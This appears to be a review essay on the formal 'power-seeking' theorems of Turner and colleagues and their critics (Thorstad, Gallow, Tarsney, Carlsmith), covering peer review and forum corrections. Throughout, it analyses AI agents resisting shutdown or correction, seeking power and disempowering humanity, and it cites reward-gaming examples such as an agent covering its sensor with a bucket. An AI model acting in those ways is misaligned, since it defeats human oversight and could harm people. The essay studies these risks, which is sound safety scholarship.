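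Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three of them separately judged whether each study measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored highly on the third criterion. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour.

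Uuk and colleagues did not take this as evidence against instrumental convergence, since the behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. They also doubt that better experiments can fully solve the problem. Researchers can't test whether a model would resist a real shutdown when it could succeed without giving it the means to do so, and no responsible experiment can do that for the most dangerous abilities.

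## From seeking some power to disempowering humanity

Suppose the theorems do describe some future AI system, and it therefore avoids being switched off. It might only copy a few files to a second server, or it might try to take permanent control of every government. Arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe need something close to the second case.

### Three claims about power

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help agents to what they will probably do. Thorstad adds a third claim, about how far they will go:

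1. Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to rule the world, because most would expect to fail and also find the prospect unappealing.

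A single reward function can represent all these concerns, for instance by giving low rewards to states in which someone has robbed a bank. But "money is useful" describes only one consideration, and predicting behaviour requires weighing all of them together. Predicting catastrophe also requires knowing how much power an agent would seek at the expense of other things.

### Thorstad's objections to the 2021 paper

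Thorstad argues that the 2021 paper mainly supports the claim that an AI already pursuing catastrophic goals would resist shutdown. That would answer someone who says we can always unplug a dangerous AI, but it gives no reason to expect a dangerous AI in the first place.

The paper's result about shutdown is broader than this reading suggests. It covers most ways of assigning rewards, including harmless ones, so an AI that wants to save whales may also avoid shutdown. The objection still holds, because an AI can avoid shutdown and leave people alone. Turner and colleagues go further only in their conjecture about resources, and in their introduction they make "no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible".

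A modeller who tries to close the gap by adding an action called "take over the world" ends up assuming most of what the argument was supposed to show. The theorems imply that most reward functions favour this action if it gives the agent a larger set of long-run options, containing a copy of those it would otherwise have. To meet that condition, the modeller has to assume that a takeover would succeed and leave the agent with more options.

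Thorstad next objects that designers might easily remove the threat. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, and the agent can also stay in any of its states, Dreamland contains a copy of the options outside.

Suppose an agent can shut down, go to A, or go to B, and exactly one of these final states has a reward. Shutting down is best in one of the three possible cases. If Dreamland, which has eight final states, replaces shutdown, entering it is best in eight of ten cases. But if the agent regards all eight dream states as the same, there are again only three cases, and entering Dreamland is best in one of them.

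Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. But if an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

As a safety measure, Dreamland would fail for any AI whose goal concerns the outside world, since an AI that wants paperclips gains nothing from Dreamland's eight options. The other half of the dilemma is more damaging, because Turner and colleagues say that the necessary symmetries occur automatically in many environments where an agent can be shut down, but this depends on how the model represents shutdown. Turner's answer about the red ghost was that the AI's own encoding determines the number of states, which helps only someone who knows the encoding.

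The last objection is that an agent acts on the reward function it has, so shuffled versions of that function don't affect what it does. Thorstad's example is an agent that shuts down because it gives shutdown a reward of 3 and every other state 2 or less. Swapping the 3 with another state's reward would change the agent's choice, but this matters only if the agent could easily have had the swapped rewards.

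He compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't just luck that these values aren't swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle his values so that they favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

Turner and colleagues concede more of this than Thorstad suggests. They write that what optimal policies tend to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about the reward function. They also point out that POWER depends on the chosen distribution. For example, if the agent is rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the greatest possible POWER. They count shuffled versions to get a claim that doesn't depend on any one belief.

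Thorstad is right that this claim predicts little about a given agent without an account of how agents get their goals. His own account is that a superintelligence would need only imperfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent could reach that conclusion and not act on it, so his account also needs support.

### What Thorstad changed after 2024

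An earlier version of the argument, by Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, listed five challenges.

| Challenge in 2024 | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Premise shifting: the theorems support a different claim from the one needed | Kept |
| Threat durability: designers might easily fix the problem | Kept, with Dreamland as the main example |
| Designer neutrality: the theorems assume almost nothing about what designers will do | No longer separate; partly absorbed into the objection about shuffled rewards |
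| Amorality: the modelled agents lack moral understanding or motivation | No longer separate; the old lady example moved to the objection about shuffled rewards |
| The wise fool: agents are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to see why they shouldn't | Dropped as a separate challenge |

The 2024 paper also used three senses of disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, or people might lose the ability to build flourishing lives or their influence over the course of civilisation. An agent that values shutdown most gains POWER by shutting itself down, but this disempowers no one in any of the three senses.

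Thorstad's 2026 paper leaves out a long section on Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In that section, he had argued that their results about indifferent agents were unsurprising, comparing such agents to himself: he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He added that designers could give the region where humans live a high weight, so that resources would flow into it. This offers little reassurance in the Bit Universe, where the agent ignores the inhabitants' wishes even in a highly weighted region.

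Thorstad's position changed most on informal arguments. In 2024, he suggested them as one way to support the worry about power without the theorems. By 2026, he was arguing that a leading informal argument fails too.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. A "world" is a way things could turn out, and each world gets a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. Gallow draws these numbers at random, under three conditions:

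- All worlds have the same expected number.
- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it.
- Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the rest.

The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Worlds also include the agent's own actions, so an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may dislike interrupting its work to seize resources.

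In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, each act is then equally likely to be the better one, even if one of them brings the agent money, computers or a longer life.

With three or more acts, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. A certain outcome may be extremely good or extremely bad, whereas averaging over several possible outcomes gives a more middling value, which less often comes first. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

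√(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes).

This is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. An agent choosing among these three acts picks them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, which match the figures in Gallow's illustration. Gallow also proves that each of three acts has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50% chance.

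Another tendency is to preserve one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between two prizes, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly pick the first. Keeping its desires lets it get the better of two worlds, while changing them gives it a third world. When the values it places on all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two-thirds of the time. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is weaker than such a requirement, since it concerns only which choice random desires favour more often.

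Agents also tend to choose acts that lead to more choices later. If ten prizes become available one at a time, and taking one ends the game, the agent passes up the first prize 90% of the time. This agrees with Turner's tic-tac-toe example, but Gallow shows that this tendency isn't a preference for survival.

In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent that settles on a complete plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, all else equal. Yet an agent that plans to play five rounds has only a 40% chance of surviving them.

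The tendencies can also conflict, because plans with more choices may leave more to chance. When a commenter described a case like this, Gallow answered, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out in your particular decision."

Gallow found no general tendency towards self-improvement, new technology or resources. The tendencies that do exist may still leave a particular act improbable. If you ask someone to pick a number up to a billion, they are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to choose either. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

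Gallow's assumptions explain some of this weakness. Gallow treats the numbers as independent, which Turner and colleagues stopped doing in 2021. Gallow also includes the agent's acts in each world. This resembles Givoli's log of past actions, which removed the tendency to avoid shutdown.

### When one situation gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney does not assume independence. He assumes instead that every way of shuffling the utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out from the start, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

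Tarsney measures a situation by its lotteries, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. He compares two situations, X and Y, in four ways:

| X's lotteries | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Include all of Y's and some others | Is more likely to choose X than Y |
| Include all of Y's, with room to improve on them in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
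| Include a relabelled copy of Y's and some others | Is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| Include a relabelled copy of Y's, with room in every direction | Is more likely to choose X than Y |

"Room in every direction" means that the agent could take any lottery from Y and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, it can therefore do slightly better in X than in Y.

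Survival fits the first row if a living agent could do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. Free information fits a weaker version, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. Extra money or computing power may fit the second row, though Tarsney admits that this requires a lot of idealisation.

The argument about survival assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it is alive. If "dead" and "alive but doing nothing" are different outcomes, as they are for Gallow's agents, the lottery available after death isn't available to a living agent. Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they allow goals to refer to different things.

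Most real choices involve trade-offs that none of the four comparisons can rank. Tarsney proves that, with three or more possible outcomes, no complete ranking of situations can always predict which of two an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. With ten outcomes, one situation in the proof lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

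| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nine outcomes good and one bad | 100% | 92% |
| Finds one outcome good and nine bad | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first situation, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. Shuffling an agent's utilities never changes which kind it is. The 2021 paper's "most" relation has to hold in every orbit, so it doesn't rank these situations either.

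Absolute power is an exception. Whatever an agent wants, no situation is better for it than one in which it can bring about any outcome with certainty, because it can then get its favourite. The same is nearly true of a situation in which it can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty.

This lets us say when an agent would take risks for such power. Suppose it values its favourite outcome at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and its prospects without an attempt at u. It should make the attempt if the probability of success is greater than u. If u is 0.3, the agent needs a chance of success above 30%, and if u is 0.95, it needs one above 95%. To apply this rule, we need to know how satisfied the agent would be without making an attempt, but not what it wants.

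Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more if some AI has a good chance of gaining near-total control than if AIs have many strong rivals, since seeking power is then dangerous and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life.

Of these formal results, this one comes closest to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, although one agent can have absolute power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would each accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's.

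Tarsney also observes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. This partly answers Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely", because a case for precautions doesn't need a high probability, though Bostrom's claim about the default outcome does. But Tarsney gives no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

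### Carlsmith's argument without the theorems

Joe Carlsmith's argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI doesn't rest on any theorem. As Thorstad summarises it, the argument makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build sufficiently powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
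4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on those before it. People have used instrumental convergence to support the claims about alignment and power-seeking, and the theorems seemed to strengthen that support. If power helps with nearly every goal, many misaligned systems have a reason to seek it, and designers will struggle to find useful goals that give no such reason.

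Carlsmith bases the claim about power-seeking on a simpler idea, which Tarsney quotes: "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives—indeed, it is so almost by definition". An agent with problematic objectives will therefore generally have incentives to gain and keep power, other things equal. This argument doesn't require counting reward functions, but the bank robbery example applies to it too, because other things often aren't equal.

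Experiments support the claim that alignment is difficult. Thorstad describes an agent meant to keep down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, which learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may also fail to notice such goals, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and might have reasons to hide them.

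Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will occur, but doubts it will be severe enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe would require an AI that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it would accept disempowerment to achieve it. He points out that many known failures involve very simple systems.

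He also told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer in conversation, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a task. In *Instrumental Choices*, models sometimes broke rules they could read, though only to take shortcuts in office work.

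Thorstad also sets a higher standard than Carlsmith's argument needs to meet. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power. If companies deploy many different systems, a few dangerous ones might be enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's defenders would still have to explain why even those few would seek that much power.

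Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took an intermediate position in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He objected that the most pessimistic form of the power-seeking argument relies on loose reasoning about incentives as if it were conclusive, and on the unstated assumption that AI systems will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. But he took seriously the more moderate worry that training is unpredictable, that models pick up strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of those behaviours could be both persistent and destructive.

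## What conference reviewers and forum commenters each caught

Before Thorstad and Gallow examined the theorems, anonymous NeurIPS reviewers had read at least two versions of the paper, and forum users had argued with Turner about it in public.

### Two submissions to NeurIPS

Around the start of 2021, Turner wrote in a comment on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that an earlier submission to NeurIPS had received two extremely positive reviews and one very negative one. He said the negative review pointed out real shortcomings, which had since been fixed. He expected the paper to do well that year at NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference.

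The earlier submission was probably in 2020, when NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) set a paper deadline of 5 June and scheduled reviews to start in July. Turner didn't say what the shortcomings were, so we can't tell whether the negative reviewer noticed any of the problems forum users found.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of papers it accepts. In 2021 it published reviews of rejected papers only if their authors chose to make them public, and few did, so later readers rarely see the criticism that led to a rejection. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2021 Venue Overview* lists 9,122 submissions and 2,334 acceptances, but only 133 rejected papers with public records, about one in fifty unsuccessful submissions.

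The 2021 submission was one of 260 papers chosen as spotlights, about one in nine of those accepted. We don't have access to its reviews and scores, so we can't say what the reviewers praised, doubted or asked Turner and colleagues to change.

### The forum's annual review

About a year after Turner published the 2019 post, LessWrong users reassessed it in their annual review, and Turner rewrote it for the occasion. He narrowed the claim that Kosoy and Shah had found to be wrong and added a warning about applying the theorems carelessly. What most goals favour depends on what the agent can already do. For example, someone who has to reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible will usually start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if they have a private jet that can take off from anywhere.

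Wentworth's review came out of the same process. It criticised the theory for treating the world as a single block without parts. Turner replied that authors always hope for reviews like this on their academic papers. He wrote that few reviewers show a clear grasp of the work, and even fewer offer criticism that makes the author feel excited instead of defensive. The paper still describes environments in the way Wentworth criticised.

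Another user valued the post for making instrumental convergence rigorous enough to withstand scrutiny from outside the field. Givoli objected that he understood instrumental convergence very well and still couldn't follow the paper after hours of trying, so he worried about using it for that purpose. He added that he might be an outlier. Turner answered that most readers had understood the important parts, although a few intelligent ones had not. He mentioned the three NeurIPS reviews in this reply. He also said he would not send the arguments to LeCun and other sceptics until the work had passed peer review.

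Turner was therefore relying on the conference to give the paper standing with people who didn't already share the forum's concerns, which the forum couldn't do. But the reviewers could give it that standing without settling whether it answered LeCun.

Commenters also asked about individual steps. The original post had said that one move is more likely to be optimal than another if it contributes more than twice as much power. ESRogs asked where the "twice" came from, and suggested that writers should say so when a step isn't supposed to be obvious. Turner answered with an analogy in which taxes stand for contributions to POWER and people stand for reward functions. Everyone in a city pays between 50 cents and $1. The western half pays $99 in total and the eastern half pays $1. At least 99 people must live in the west and at most two in the east, so the west has at least 49.5 times as many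 people. (Turner wrote 44.5.) Turner later withdrew the comment, which the forum still displays with a note that its author no longer endorses it.

The rewritten post also introduced an error, the 91% figure in its counterexample with skewed rewards. At the post's discount rate of 0.12, its formula gives about 51%. The counterexample still works because going up is optimal slightly more often than going right, but the post's claim that the "vast majority" of agents go up is wrong. The figure remained after the annual review, and Turner's website repeats it.

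### The same theorem as good news

A later commenter on the post objected to how the theorems were described. Turner had presented them as showing that optimal policies tend to seek power, which sounds alarming, but he could have said that optimal policies tend to avoid irreversible changes, which sounds reassuring. The commenter suspected that many readers would then have felt better about corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Two people with opposite views might each find support in the theorems if they saw them without any explanation.

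Turner answered that agents keep their options open only to use them later. In a tree-shaped environment, most utility functions favour the branch with the most endpoints, but every agent finishes at one endpoint with no choices left. The commenter then asked about a tree in which the agent could travel one branch in both directions.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can visit a workshop and come back, or go through one of three one-way doors into separate rooms. It can stay in any of these five places forever, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the robot maximises average reward, visiting the workshop first is always optimal, because the detour doesn't change its long-run average. Going through a particular door first is optimal for only a fifth of reward functions. But for three-fifths of them, the best place is behind one of the doors, so the robot eventually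 makes a move it can't undo.

The cheerful version therefore gets the first step right but the outcome wrong, as with the vase. The commenter's point is still a reason not to treat the title as a finding in itself. The theorems show that certain choices keep more options available, but readers need other evidence to judge whether an AI that keeps its options open is more likely to resist people or to be careful with their belongings.

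### Givoli's advice about citing the paper

In 2021, after reading version 7 of the paper, Givoli advised against using it for outreach, even if NeurIPS or ICML accepted it, and especially against citing it as formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment. Givoli found the comment awkward to write but thought people in the field should publish such opinions.

The comment briefly disappeared from the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for alignment researchers. Givoli asked whoever had removed it to explain. Turner apologised, saying he thought he had accidentally moved it to the Alignment Forum and had been trying to undo that. Shimi, who disagreed with Givoli about the paper, was glad that the comment was public.

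Turner first answered that the paper did not claim to prove a core alignment argument. Givoli replied that the title could still give that impression, and that an influential critic of AI safety seemed to have taken an earlier version as a formalization of the instrumental convergence thesis. Givoli also hadn't found a limitations section. Turner pointed to the introduction and to the paragraph on future work, which mentions partial observability and policies that aren't optimal.

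Turner said he still agreed with the advice, which had been useful a year earlier when the paper was very different, but he no longer thought anyone needed to repeat it. He said his claims were more carefully qualified than those in most other work he could recall, and he would not add more caveats unless someone showed him a specific, blatant oversight.

Turner was right that the conclusion disclaims a proof about superintelligent agents. But Givoli was worried about what would happen when other people cited the paper, because readers of those citations wouldn't see the caveat. The following year, Turner's dissertation described the theorems as suggesting that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. Since Turner himself read so much into them, Givoli had good reason to expect that others would too.

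### Correct proofs, clear conditions and real agents

The criticisms of the paper concern three questions: whether the proofs are correct, whether readers can tell when the theorems apply, and whether the results are relevant to AI systems that people will build. The conference asked its reviewers about some of these more than others.

According to Paper Copilot's list of fields, the 2021 NeurIPS review form asked for a summary, a main review, comments on limitations and societal impact, one overall rating, the reviewer's confidence, and the time spent on the review. A reviewer who trusted the proofs but doubted their relevance had to combine both judgements in one rating. In 2022, NeurIPS added separate ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution to help senior reviewers understand the overall rating.

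NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) also required authors to say whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's contributions and scope, whether they describe limitations and possible harms to society, and whether they state all the assumptions behind their theoretical results.

**Proofs.** Conference reviewers are well placed to question the proofs, but checking them takes a long time. The paper is 12 pages long, or 44 with its appendices, which contain the proofs. None of the critics discussed so far has shown that a theorem in the accepted paper is false. Turner's 2019 mistake was misinterpreting a result, and the problem with Pac-Man's random ghosts comes from applying a corollary to a game that doesn't meet its conditions. Even in his May 2023 warning, Turner calls the post's narrow technical claims correct.

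Turner and colleagues could truthfully say that they had stated every assumption, because each result lists its conditions. The checklist does not cover Givoli's complaint, which was about whether a reader could recognise an environment that satisfies those conditions. A reviewer could raise this as a clarity problem, but would have to try the theorems on several environments to notice it, as Givoli did with the one-way street.

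The 2021 review form came closest to covering real agents in its section on limitations and societal impact. In their paragraph on societal impact, Turner and colleagues considered that the theory might somehow help future researchers build power-seeking agents that disempower people, but they judged that the benefit of understanding the risk outweighed this. They did not consider that the theory might mislead people who wanted to prevent such agents, the harm Turner later warned about.

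The rewritten post had already listed limits that bear on this question, much like those in the paper. It then used an analogy to argue that the results should worry people anyway. Suppose you had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings would usually make your computer explode and kill you. Even though your thesis isn't a random string, you would wait to type it until you understood what causes the explosions.

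The analogy supports being careful, and that may be all Turner wanted from it. We can't use it to estimate how dangerous the thesis is, because that depends on whether the explosions come from something that ordinary writing shares with random strings. The same uncertainty applies to AI systems, because people choose reward functions for a purpose and training then shapes what an agent does with them.

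The post also made the stronger claim that if a single state represents deactivation, there is no reasonable model in which most agents agree to be deactivated. This is true of most of the post's examples at discount rates close to 1, but it can fail at lower rates, as in the earlier example where the agent has to pass through a junction to avoid shutdown.

A position paper can start with the question about real agents, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann do in theirs for the 2024 ICLR conference. They begin with how developers train large models, and argue that systems trained this way could learn misaligned goals that carry over to new situations, and could then pursue those goals by seeking power. Ngo had earlier told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong place to start. The position paper's argument is less certain than a theorem, but its reviewers have to consider whether it describes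 trained systems.

### How much one committee's decision means

In the year NeurIPS accepted the paper, the organisers tested how consistent the reviewing was by giving about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers. The organisers estimated that if they repeated the whole process, about half of the accepted papers would be different.

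A disagreement rate of 23% can affect nearly half of the accepted papers. If each committee accepts 25 of the same 100 papers and they disagree about 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected. If both had chosen their 25 at random, they would have disagreed about 37 or 38 on average. The reviews therefore carry real information, but whether a borderline paper is accepted depends heavily on who reads it.

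Turner's earlier submission drew the same kind of disagreement within a single group of reviewers, two of whom were enthusiastic and one strongly critical. Acceptance in 2021 is some evidence that the paper was good, but much weaker evidence about any particular property, such as whether its theorems apply to trained agents. Even two committees that agreed could have missed the same problem.

### Who found what

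The table lists the main criticisms and what Turner or his co-authors did about them.

| Flaw or limit | Who raised it | Where and when | Did the text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that optimal policies always tend to seek power | Kosoy and Shah | directly to Turner, after the 2019 post | Yes, soon afterwards |
| Shortcomings that Turner did not name | one NeurIPS reviewer | earlier submission, probably 2020 | Yes, according to Turner |
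| Nothing "converges" in the definition | Critch | comments to Turner, before the rewritten post | Yes, but Turner later restored the old term in the post |
| The environment has no parts | Wentworth | LessWrong's annual review | No |
| No simple description of the environments covered | Givoli | forum, 2021 | Partly |
| Optimal policies avoid breaking the vase | Givoli | forum, 2021 | Yes, to "immediately" breaking it |
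| Pac-Man's ghosts may move at random | Givoli | forum, 2021 | A general caution about chance, but none beside the Pac-Man example |
| Optimal policies may say little about trained ones | Ngo, among others | forum exchange with Turner | Yes, with disclaimers in 2023 |
| Reward may not be the agent's goal | Turner | *Reward is not the optimization target*, 2022 | Yes, with a footnote and a warning in 2023 |
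| The same result could sound reassuring | a forum commenter | comments on the 2019 post | No |

Most of the named entries come from the forum or from people who wrote to Turner directly, partly because forum comments are public and show who wrote them. The paper's acknowledgements list 29 people by name, followed by the anonymous reviewers, but don't specify who prompted which change, so one negative review might have led to more improvements than several long forum threads.

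The table does show that the forum added the chance to return to the paper over several versions. Givoli could reply when an answer was unsatisfactory, which made the claim about the vase more precise. Ngo and Turner also used the forum to argue about whether optimal policies were worth studying at all.

But forum users didn't always persuade Turner at the time, and he accepted Ngo's objection only later.

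### Where readers can find the corrections

Readers today will get a different impression of the theorems depending on where they look them up. In August 2026, the conference's proceedings page for the paper by Turner and colleagues still gave only the title, author names and abstract. The conference's poster page had the same abstract, and neither page mentioned the later doubts.

In a note attached to the preprint, Turner and colleagues state that since acceptance they have updated the paper to point out that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from policies learned in the real world. Library catalogues copy such notes automatically, so this correction now appears in the catalogue of the Czech Academy of Sciences, but not on the conference's own page.

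The two abstracts also differ slightly. The proceedings version refers to agents pursuing "the objectives we specify for them", while the preprint has "their objectives". The preprint's wording doesn't assume that an agent adopts the goal its designers specify, which fits Turner's later view. But a draft Turner quoted on the forum also has "their objectives", so the difference may not be a correction.

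The forum post has the most visible correction, because in May 2023 Turner added a warning about the relevance of the mathematics above the first line. The text below it still presents power-seeking as a likely reason why capable, goal-directed agents are dangerous by default. According to a note from July 2021, the post also describes version 6 of the paper, which is now outdated.

Authors can revise a preprint or edit a forum post themselves, while a proceedings page is meant to preserve what the conference accepted. That purpose is sensible, and nothing in the accepted theorems needed retracting. But a researcher who wants a respectable reference will usually cite the conference version, which lacks the warning.

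### How later work uses the theorems

The later doubts matter more for some uses of the theorems than for others. The table compares four works from 2024 and 2025 and one reference page.

| Work | What it takes from the theorems | How the later doubts bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) | One of several reasons to expect harm from extremely successful reward maximisation | Very little, because it discusses an agent that does maximise reward |
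| Thorstad (2024) | An attempt to support the claim that AI agents are likely to seek power | They would strengthen his criticism, but are not one of his five challenges |
| *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) | The concern behind tests for scheming | They weaken the motivation, but not the results of tests on trained models |
| *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) | Limited support for Bostrom's thesis | It stresses a different limit, the assumptions about goals and environments |
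| Longterm Wiki | A summary of the formal results | It reproduces part of the 2023 footnote about reward and goals |

Of these five, only Longterm Wiki clearly relays the text that Turner and colleagues added in 2023. The two philosophical works reach cautious conclusions through their own arguments. Thorstad describes the theorems as attempts to formalize the idea that artificial agents are likely to be power-seeking, then argues that they fail to support it. His reading is close to the one Givoli had warned about, but he adopts it in order to reject it.
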